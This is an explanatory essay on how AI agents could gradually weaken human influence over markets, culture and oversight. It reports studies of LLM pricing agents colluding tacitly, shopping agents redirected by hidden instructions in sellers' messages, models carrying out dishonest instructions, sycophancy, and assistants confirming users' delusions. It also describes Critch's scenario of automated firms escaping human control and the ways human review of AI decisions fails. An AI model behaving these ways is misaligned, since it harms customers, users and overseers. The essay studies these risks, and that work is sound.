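Suppose two employers each want to hire one of three applicants, and one applicant, Ana, is much better than the others. Each employer ranks the applicants, and the employers choose in random order. Human staff put Ana first 75% of the time and last otherwise. A hiring program puts her first 90% of the time and last otherwise, but it gives both employers the same ranking.

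| How the employers rank applicants | Each employer's chance of hiring Ana | Chance that either hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both use staff | 46.9% each | 93.8% |
| One uses the program, the other uses staff | 56.3% and 41.3% | 97.5% |
| Both use the program | 45% each | 90% |

Each employer improves its chance of hiring Ana by switching to the program, whatever the other does. But when both switch, each does slightly worse than when both used staff, and Ana is more likely to end up without a job. Staff at the second employer could notice her after the first had missed her, but a shared program that misses her at one employer also misses her at the other.

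Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a more general version in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They showed that when many decision-makers rely on the same system, which they call monoculture, the average hire can be worse even if the system is more accurate than any of the human evaluators it replaces. The problem disappears if the system is accurate enough. In the example, sharing the program would be better than using staff if it recognised Ana more than 93.8% of the time.

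In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured how often different systems fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems' mistakes were independent. This ratio was reliably higher for systems trained on the same data. Starting from the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an employer that compares rejection rates by race could easily miss someone whom every system rejects.

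Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues later examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech (*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, 2023). They found people whom every available product misclassified. When a product improved, most of the benefit went to people whom other products already classified correctly. The systems weren't choosing employees or borrowers, so this is evidence about shared mistakes in general.

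An American court case may provide more direct evidence. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed him to pursue age-discrimination claims on behalf of other applicants over 40. The ruling did not decide whether the software had discriminated, which Workday denies.

Language models can treat borrowers unequally too. In a 2024 experiment with real mortgage applications, Donald Bowen and colleagues found that models recommended rejecting Black applicants more often than white applicants with identical finances. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval. Telling the model to avoid bias almost eliminated the difference in approvals, so a careful bank could fix this easily. But if most banks buy the same product and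 don't test it, a borrower may not be able to find a fairer lender.

Lenders have long shared information through credit reports, with some of the same risks. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 5% of consumers had credit report errors that could make their loans more expensive. American consumers can see these reports and dispute false entries, but when a model rates an applicant's writing poorly, there may be no recorded fact for her to correct.

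Applicants can also benefit when employers share a system. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled a market with many employers and applicants. With a shared system, more applicants got their first choice, although employers usually hired less suitable people. The shared system also reduced the advantage of sending more applications, because when employers make independent mistakes, each extra application is another chance to be overrated. People with good agents may soon be able to send hundreds of applications.

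### Prices that rise without an agreement

Agents that set prices can leave customers worse off while doing what their owners want. Suppose two firms sell similar products to a market of 100 possible customers, and each product costs $1 to make. In a standard economic model, competition leads each firm to charge about $1.47 and earn $22 a week. If both charged $1.92, they would earn $34 each. But one firm could then cut its price to $1.66 and earn $41, leaving the other with $20. High prices last only if each firm expects that undercutting the other would start a price war that costs it more than it gains from the cut.

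Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs could learn by trial and error to charge high prices in a simulated market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. But a firm can use a language model without training it for a particular market.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices, sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself. The agents could not talk to each other, and their instructions were to earn long-run profits, with no mention of collusion. They still settled on prices well above the competitive level. With a second set of instructions, which included a reminder that charging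 less than a competitor usually increases sales, the agents set lower prices, but these were still above the competitive level. The agents' notes suggest that they avoided cutting prices partly because they expected that doing so would start a price war.

Language-model agents can also limit competition by dividing markets among themselves, as agents selling several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

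Competition law usually forbids agreements between firms, but these agents made none. A regulator would find only ordinary instructions to earn a profit. The findings come from small simulated markets, and high prices should be harder to sustain when there are many sellers or new firms can easily enter. Still, a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues suggests the problem can occur outside simulations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not after only one had.

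### When the customers are agents too

Customers could respond with agents that compare hundreds of sellers, detect misleading offers and negotiate discounts. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated such a market, with 100 customer agents ordering meals or home repairs from 300 business agents. The best models made nearly ideal purchases when the search tool found the right businesses. They did worse with more realistic searches, and more options often led to worse choices.

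The customer agents strongly favoured the first acceptable offer they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. If real customers' agents behaved this way, a restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food. Developers could counter this by making an agent wait for several offers before choosing. Some models were also vulnerable to fake credentials or to hidden instructions in a seller's messages, which could redirect their payments. Better models were more resistant to these tricks.

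Even a careful buying agent may have narrower tastes than the people it serves. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) raises the concern that models reproduce average preferences and that most people will use one of a few similar models.

Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents concentrated their purchases on a few products, and that a model update could substantially change which ones. After such an update, a small manufacturer could lose much of its sales overnight, even though its product, its price and its customers' wishes had not changed. Agents that know more about their users should make more varied purchases, but Reusens and colleagues note that models follow uncommon preferences less reliably than common ones.

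### Habits that form between agents

Firms that trade regularly develop conventions, such as paying within 30 days or splitting the cost of a late delivery. Agents could develop their own. The naming experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli shows how this might happen. Groups of agents in the experiment favoured some names even though single agents did not.

In the basic version of the experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters as a name. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five meetings and no information that it belonged to a larger group. Most groups settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds.

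A group of agents can acquire a preference that its members lack, because the group's choice also depends on how agents respond to disagreement. Suppose agents trading for the first time are equally likely to propose payment in 30 or 60 days. After a disagreement, the agent that proposed 30 days has a 60% chance of switching to 60, while the one that proposed 60 has only a 40% chance of switching to 30. On average, each disagreement then adds 0.2 agents to the number proposing 60 days. In a large market, 60 days will almost certainly become the standard term.

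A small supplier that has to wait an extra month for payment might need to borrow to pay its staff. Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority, once large enough, could replace an established convention. A large buyer might do this by running many agents that never accept 30-day terms, but a trade association could use the same method to restore them. Real agents would also have contracts and instructions from their owners, so they could resist a convention more easily than agents playing a game about letters.

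### The production web

If agents both run firms and trade for them, part of the economy might stop serving people. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch described one way this could happen. In his scenario, firms use AI to help their managers, then to replace them, because automated firms make decisions faster and win business from the others. These firms increasingly trade with one another, forming a network that Critch calls a production web. The objectives that guide its growth don't quite match human well-being. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the network too much to shut it down. The firms eventually use up resources that people need to live but machines don't.

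Firms in this scenario would still need customers, but those customers could be other firms. For example, a mine sells ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a factory that makes mining robots, which sells the robots to the mine. All three can grow without selling to households, provided they keep spending their income on expansion. Each step in the scenario still depends on people failing to intervene.

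| What the scenario assumes | What people could do |
|---|---|
| Automated firms outperform firms with human managers | Owners could reserve major decisions for people, and customers could prefer firms that do |
| Owners let the firms reinvest their profits | Shareholders could demand dividends or replace the board |
| Firms can grow by trading mainly with each other | Consumers have little influence here, but governments could tax the firms and limit their use of land, water and power |
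| The law allows firms to operate without real human control | Regulators could require a named person to understand and approve important decisions |
| People notice the danger too late | Regulators could monitor how much firms sell to people and keep essential supplies under separate control |

Owners seem to be the biggest obstacle to the scenario, because they gain nothing from a firm that expands forever and never pays dividends. However, many shares belong to pension funds and other investors who rarely challenge the managers of a profitable firm, and share prices may rise so steadily that nobody asks for a dividend. A firm that pays out its profits will also grow more slowly than one that doesn't.

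Laws already require some human involvement. A British company, for instance, must have at least one director who is a natural person, but that director could still sign whatever the agent recommends. Limits on physical resources are harder to avoid, because a factory needs land and electricity wherever its managers are. But a country with strict limits may lose the factory to one without them.

The faster the automated firms grow, the less time people have to respond. If these firms start with 5% of the economy and grow by 10% a year while the rest grows by 2%, they will make up half of it after about 39 years, which allows for many elections and changes in the law. If they grow by 30% a year, it takes about 12 years, which allows for only a few.

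Critch thinks the process could continue if any single firm or agent were removed, because another would take its place. In the comments on his post, Paul Christiano put more weight on AI systems failing to serve their owners, as Davidson later did in his critique of gradual disempowerment. The disagreement is largely about whether owners who understood the danger could agree on limits in time. Nobody has observed a production web, so the idea is a reason to watch trade between automated firms, not a forecast.

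### Who gets a good agent?

Unequal access to agents can change people's position in society even if every agent does what its user wants. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because one person can direct many of them and because they compete directly with each other.

Suppose a tenant would pay up to $1,300 a month for a flat, and the landlord would accept $1,000. If their agents bargain equally well, they might agree on $1,150. If the landlord's agent is better and captures 80% of the $300 difference, the rent will be $1,240, which costs the tenant an extra $1,080 a year. This happens even though her agent understands what she wants and acts in her interest. The landlord can spend part of the gain on an even better agent next year, while the tenant has less to spend on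 hers.

Open models don't necessarily give everyone equal access to agents, because running and adapting these models takes computers and skill. An agent also needs permission to use banks, property websites and other services, so the companies that run these services can decide whose agents work well. People with few alternatives may depend most on their agents and suffer most when those agents fail.

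On the other hand, rich people already have lawyers, accountants and personal assistants, so a cheap agent may help people without them much more. Models have been getting cheaper to use, and Sharp and colleagues suggest that a basic agent may eventually be good enough for many tasks. Running more agents also brings smaller gains when the agents are very similar.

Experiments with AI assistants offer some support for this. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained most. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which help with writing CVs made job seekers more likely to be hired. But when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, the owners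 who were already doing well improved and those who were struggling did worse. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the gains for inexperienced workers would last if agents did the whole job instead of assisting them.

The quality of other people's agents matters more when people are competing for the same thing. A tenant claiming a housing allowance needs an agent that can complete the form correctly, and it makes no difference to her if the landlord has a better one. But if she is bidding against fifty people for the only vacant flat in her street, having the same cheap agent as everyone else gives her no advantage, and she could lose the flat if hers is slightly worse.

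## How could agents' choices change cultural norms?

Much of what landlords and tenants expect of each other isn't in the lease. Many landlords forgive a first late payment, and many tenants fix a dripping tap without asking for money. These customs are institutions too, but nobody enacted them, and no law could easily restore them if they disappeared. AI agents could change them if people copied the agents' habits, took their advice, or let them handle dealings that people used to conduct by custom.

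### How customs spread

In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed a theory that explains cultural change in roughly the way biologists explain the evolution of species. People do the same thing in different ways, learn these ways from each other, and adopt some more often than others. For example, some landlords charge a late fee and others don't. A new landlord learns of both practices from relatives or an online forum and adopts whichever causes less trouble. After many such choices, one practice can become the norm, even if nobody set out to spread it.

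Researchers call these steps variation, transmission and selection. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine Culture* that AI affects all three. One of their examples of new variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. The quality of professionals' moves had hardly improved since 1950, but it rose suddenly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and invented moves that neither they nor the program had used before.

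Chatbots help transmit culture because people learn from them much as they learn from teachers or books. Recommendation systems affect selection by choosing which posts and products people see. People also select among models by rating their answers or switching to a rival. Text written by today's models enters the training data of later ones, which can repeat the same patterns. Agents that deal mainly with each other may also form their own conventions. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that a population of such agents meets all the conditions for evolution.

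People don't keep everything they learn from a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes an experiment in which people copied an AI's better but unintuitive solution, which later learners did not adopt. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) finds that such solutions can last if, among other things, people can easily teach them and can see that they work better. Charging late fees meets both conditions, since anyone can learn it and the landlord sees the extra money at once.

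*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) objects that such theories treat people as passive imitators, although people think ideas through and change them before passing them on. The example of the Go players supports this objection. If people usually rework what they learn, they will copy an agent's habits less faithfully than a simple copying theory predicts.

### When a custom no longer needs people

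Kulveit and colleagues use the theory of cultural evolution to extend the idea of gradual disempowerment to culture. Some customs spread because they help the people who follow them, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses, as parasites do. Both kinds have always needed people to carry them. Communities whose customs harmed them too much tended to lose out to other communities, and their customs disappeared with them. Even a harmless custom can die out if too few people follow it. The Shakers, an American religious group, required celibacy and therefore depended on converts. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

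A harmful practice can die out because it loses followers faster than they recruit new ones. AI agents could keep it going by recruiting people themselves. Suppose 10,000 people follow a dangerous fasting diet. Each month, 10% of them give up or become too ill to continue, and followers persuade eight newcomers for every 100 existing followers. The number of followers falls by 2% a month, to about 900 after ten years. If AI agents that earn commission on diet products recruit another 500 people a month, the number instead rises towards 25,000, where the 500 recruits offset the net monthly loss of 2%. The diet would still harm each follower as much as before.

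An advertising campaign could also change norms for as long as somebody paid for it, so the argument about AI depends on further conditions. AI systems would have to produce much of what people read and hear, which is becoming plausible. They would also have to favour some ideas for reasons unrelated to whether those ideas help people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of this. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users shared its replies, newspapers reported on them, and the reports entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

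Whoever runs the agents would have to be able to do without the people they harm, and this condition seems the furthest from being met. A diet company loses its income if its customers become too ill to work. Automated firms that traded mainly with each other would not face this limit, so the cultural argument depends heavily on something like Critch's production web. Change would also have to come too fast for people to learn to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies were slow to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and they expect AI to develop harmful ideas faster.

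Customs have depended on people to keep them going. This ruled out customs that destroyed their followers, but it did little to stop customs that made them suffer. Foot-binding crippled girls in China, yet it lasted for centuries because a woman with broken feet could still marry and raise children. AI would therefore matter most for the spread of extreme customs, because people already keep many less harmful ones going without it.

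Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which human art and customs flourish but matter less. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have gained new tools and wider audiences but remain marginal in the states around them. They don't consider this outcome obviously bad in itself, but people would have less power to correct a harmful trend.

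### Changes in speech and writing

Most of the effects measured so far concern language, because words are easy to count. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) have since extended the data in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* to April 2026, and it now covers 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes. They compared the use of words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", with that of a combination of words that it does not favour but whose use had followed the same course before its release in November 2022.

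Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than the comparison predicted. The share was just over 30% higher for education and business podcasts, although the education result could be due to chance, and there was no rise for sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

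By early 2026, use of "delve" had fallen to 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample of podcasts. OpenAI's newer models used the word less, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers also began to avoid it once the public associated it with AI. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. So people can reject a pattern in AI output as well as copy it, at least once they recognise it.

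People often don't notice when a chatbot influences their choice of words. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed the pattern. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people, so a chatbot may influence someone's vocabulary in conversation no more than a friend does. But a popular chatbot repeats the same habits to hundreds of millions of people, while friends' habits vary.

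Writing assistants can also make one group's writing style more like another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and to draft an email requesting leave. Just over half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model tended to suggest pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another who had AI suggestions wrote about sweets, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

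The average similarity between an Indian text and an American one was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A program that predicted the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5% for texts written with it. For the emails, which didn't mention festivals or foods that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The Indian texts moved further towards the Americans' usual style than the American texts moved towards the Indians', although both shifts were small.

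The similarity figures are less certain than they look, because the statistical test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that this common measure of similarity responds to length first. That criticism probably matters less here, because the texts were similar in length and the country-guessing program did not use that measure.

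Stories can become less varied even when each person's writing improves. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories, some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories 8.1% more novel when writers could request up to five ideas, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories also became more alike, by about 9% of the range found among stories that people wrote alone. Each writer had a good reason to use the model, but readers had less variety to choose from. The writers who used AI all used the same model, so a mixture of models might preserve more variety.

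Papers from 2026 mostly agree that writing style is becoming more uniform, but they are less clear about whether content is too, or how much of the change AI caused. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trisals in which models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) says that controlled studies only partially support the claim that AI makes writing more uniform. It cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which style converged but the core content stayed the same.

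Some of the convergence is also older than chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well a program could detect scientists' native languages from their English. The program's performance fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over the whole period, but most of the fall came before ChatGPT, around 2016, when machine translation improved. The later fall was not statistically significant, and native speakers of Chinese stayed as easy to identify or became easier.

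Earlier media made language more uniform too. When Italian television began in 1954, many Italians spoke mainly a regional language or dialect, and broadcasts helped spread standard Italian. The dialects lost some speakers as a result, but people from Sicily and Piedmont could understand each other, and the broadcasts did not give them the same customs. AI could even help keep languages diverse. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, people have used language models to help revive languages close to extinction. But models still handle languages with little written text badly, so a speaker who lets a model correct her writing may lose what was distinctive about it.

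### Letting a machine do the cheating

People who use the same words can still disagree about whether it is acceptable to lie for money, so moral norms need separate evidence. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks in which people could earn more by cheating, such as reporting the result of a die roll, and could delegate the reporting to a machine. Participants asked for more cheating when they did not have to tell the machine exactly what to do. They could set a goal of more profit without spelling out the lie, as they would have to if they wrote a rule telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two.

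A landlord might be ashamed to invent a stain on the carpet to keep a tenant's deposit, but feel comfortable telling an agent to recover as much of the deposit as possible. Köbis and colleagues found that machines were much more likely than human agents to carry out plainly dishonest instructions. Guardrails reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. A human letting agent who refused to invent the stain would have protected the tenant and helped maintain the norm against such lies.

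Delegation can weaken honesty and generosity even without AI. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that people choosing a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick agents who gave the least away. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites that experiment and another, by Cohn and colleagues, in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. In the game it studied, where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss, delegation to artificial agents instead made behaviour more cooperative.

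People also don't seem to treat others worse for delegating. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants dealt with a language model deciding for another person. They were about as generous when that person had chosen to delegate as when the model had taken over at random.

The effect of delegation therefore depends on the task and on how people give their instructions. A person who cheats through a machine may still believe that cheating is wrong, so these experiments measure behaviour, not changes in norms. But if many landlords' agents made false claims about deposits, tenants would expect such claims and might start to exaggerate their own complaints, which would give honest landlords less reason to stay honest.

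### Advice about right and wrong

Models can also influence moral judgements directly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and one that argued from consequences. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

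The researchers measured respect for rules and concern for consequences separately. In the usual form of this method, each dilemma has one version in which harming someone does more good than harm and another in which it doesn't. If R₁ is the share of useful harms a person rejects and R₂ the share of useless harms she rejects, her scores are:

Consequences: U = R₂ − R₁

Rules: D = R₁ / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 50% of the useful harms and 90% of the useless ones scores 0.4 on concern for consequences (U) and 0.83 on respect for rules (D). If she later rejects 42% and 92%, U rises to 0.5 and D hardly changes. Lyu and colleagues found this pattern after people talked with the chatbot that argued from consequences. Conversations with the other chatbot raised D and left U about the same.

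Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their respect for rules and by 0.98 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the first gap had shrunk by about 40%, to 0.53, and the second by a quarter, to 0.73. These are larger declines than the slight decay Lyu and colleagues describe. If the effects kept fading at this rate, they would mostly disappear within a few months, although consulting the same assistant every week might keep renewing them.

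Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the chatbot's arguments about those cases without changing their general principles. This part of the study also had no group without a chatbot. In a second experiment, however, the shifts extended to participants' opinions of social and political policies, so participants were probably doing more than remembering the chatbot's arguments.

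In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot could shift people's moral judgments for at least two weeks, though they tested only 53 people. Participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Ratings that began above 5 fell from an average of about 7.5 to 7.0, and averaged 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

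The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme answers tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as an explanation. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the acts, a judgment closer to the decisions institutions make. Teng and colleagues say studies over months or years are needed.

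In both experiments, researchers told the chatbot to change people's minds. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction, but they can influence behaviour by flattering the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who received flattering advice became less willing to repair a conflict. This may partly be because the flattering model's replies mentioned the other person less often. People also trusted that model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Since users prefer flattery, companies that compete for users have a reason to keep it, which could weaken the custom of apologising after a quarrel.

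### From a shared word to a changed norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. A podcaster can start saying "delve" without anyone's agreement, but a Chinese family that stopped binding its daughter's feet risked her chances of marriage unless other families stopped too. Reformers in the late nineteenth century solved this by having families promise to leave their daughters' feet unbound and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, foot-binding largely ended within a generation.

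A shared word is therefore still far from a changed norm. Advice would have to change what people do outside experiments, and then what they expect and approve of in each other. None of these studies measured changes in expectations or approval. *Technohybridism* (2026) treats when a popular usage becomes a norm as a separate question from whether machines spread the usage.

A norm could change even if most people never consult an agent. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one well-connected source always favours a particular word, and the word spread to people who had no direct contact with the source. The same could happen to the custom of forgiving late rent. Suppose 80% of landlords forgive a first late payment, and a quarter reconsider their policy each year. Some of them copy a randomly chosen landlord. Others ask an AI assistant, which recommends forgiveness in only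 40% of cases. The rest use their own judgement and decide to forgive in 80% of cases.

| How landlords who reconsider decide | Forgive after 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ask the assistant, 50% copy | 61% | 51% | 40% |
| 10% ask the assistant, 90% copy | 75% | 71% | 40% |
| 10% ask the assistant, 80% copy, 10% use their own judgement | 75% | 72% | 60% |

If landlords only copy each other or follow the assistant, the custom eventually falls to the assistant's level, however few consult it. Copying spreads whatever others already do, so only the assistant steadily shifts the custom. When a tenth of the landlords who reconsider use their own judgement, the decline stops halfway. But when few landlords use the assistant, the two cases still look almost the same after ten years, so even a long study might not distinguish them.

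The example leaves out disapproval, which distinguishes a norm from a habit. If landlords think badly of anyone who charges a late fee, the custom could last much longer than these figures suggest. But if most landlords came to believe that everyone else charged the fee, the custom could collapse quickly, even if most still thought forgiveness was right.

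## Would people notice the change and be able to reverse it?

If the custom of forgiving late rent faded over ten years, many tenants would never know that it had existed. People can correct a change like this only if someone sees the harm, someone has the power to act on it, and going back is feasible. Robodebt eventually met all three conditions, because claimants found the error, courts could rule against the government, and the agency could go back to checking people's actual earnings. Even so, the scheme ran for more than four years. AI agents could make each condition harder to meet, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people's loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

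### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by promising that a person will check them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents that rely on this promise and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption that these checks work. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's recommendation didn't reliably help either, because it could make people trust the recommendation more even when it was wrong.

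Part of the problem is that offices adopt an algorithm because it does some of the work better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. The more accurate the algorithm is, the more careful a reviewer must be to avoid adding more errors than she removes. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 claims and gets 2% of them wrong. A caseworker reviews them all and corrects half of the 200 errors, but she also wrongly changes 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions. She removes 100 errors and adds 294, leaving 394 instead of 200. Her review reduces the total only if she wrongly changes less than about 1% of the correct decisions. If the agent got 20% of claims wrong and she still corrected half the errors, that limit would be 12.5%.

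Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, may be weaker in real offices than in experiments. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something outside their normal work. When experts did a task from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Green also mentions that staff at a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

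One interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the British public sector, said a social worker had asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. She read the summary and found that it described something completely different. If she hadn't read it, her client might have received the wrong care.

### Learning when to distrust an agent

The social worker could compare the summary with the assessment, but reviewers who can't make such a comparison may never learn that an agent is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an advisor. In some versions the model always argued for the correct answer at first, and in others for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded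 them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, so they had not learned to tell the two apart.

Appeals give a benefits office very incomplete feedback on an agent's decisions. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 valid claims. If 50 of those claimants appeal and 40 win, the manager learns of 40 errors. She may conclude that the agent wrongly refuses 0.4% of valid claims when the true figure is 5%.

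Reviewers may also become less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had a financial reason to be accurate. In an office, a reviewer who admits doubt often asks the claimant for another document, while one who doesn't could refuse the claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work.

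A reviewer also can't catch an error in a file that never reaches her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which reports a small experiment on how systems choose which outputs to send for review, makes this point about public services. The experiment did not test reviewers. If the housing office sends its caseworker only the claims that the agent marks as uncertain, she will never see the mistakes it makes confidently.

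*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests detecting empty review by checking how often officials override a system and whether they approve decisions faster than anyone could read them. An official who approves 300 files in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each. The override rate alone is weaker evidence, because an official who never disagrees could be careless or could be supervising a very good agent. The office could distinguish these cases by adding files with known errors to the official's queue.

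Most research on human oversight concerns systems that make a recommendation and wait for a person to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the usual models of oversight all assume such a system, whereas an agent may take many actions before anyone reviews them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. Nobody yet has good evidence on how often officials catch an agent's mistakes in ordinary work.

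### What 1.5 million conversations show

When people consult an assistant privately, nobody else reviews the conversation, so only they can notice the harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used language models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

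They looked for three ways in which a conversation could separate people from their own judgement, and graded each from none to severe.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant supports a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it who is right or wrong | The user leaves moral judgement to it altogether |
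| Actions | The user hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Only about one conversation in 1,300 could severely distort someone's beliefs, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort beliefs. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

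These figures measure the potential for harm, since asking for advice can be sensible, as when patients defer to doctors. Signs of actual harm appeared in far fewer conversations: 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had adopted conspiracy theories and ended relationships because of them, and most of these users still believed the theories. The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

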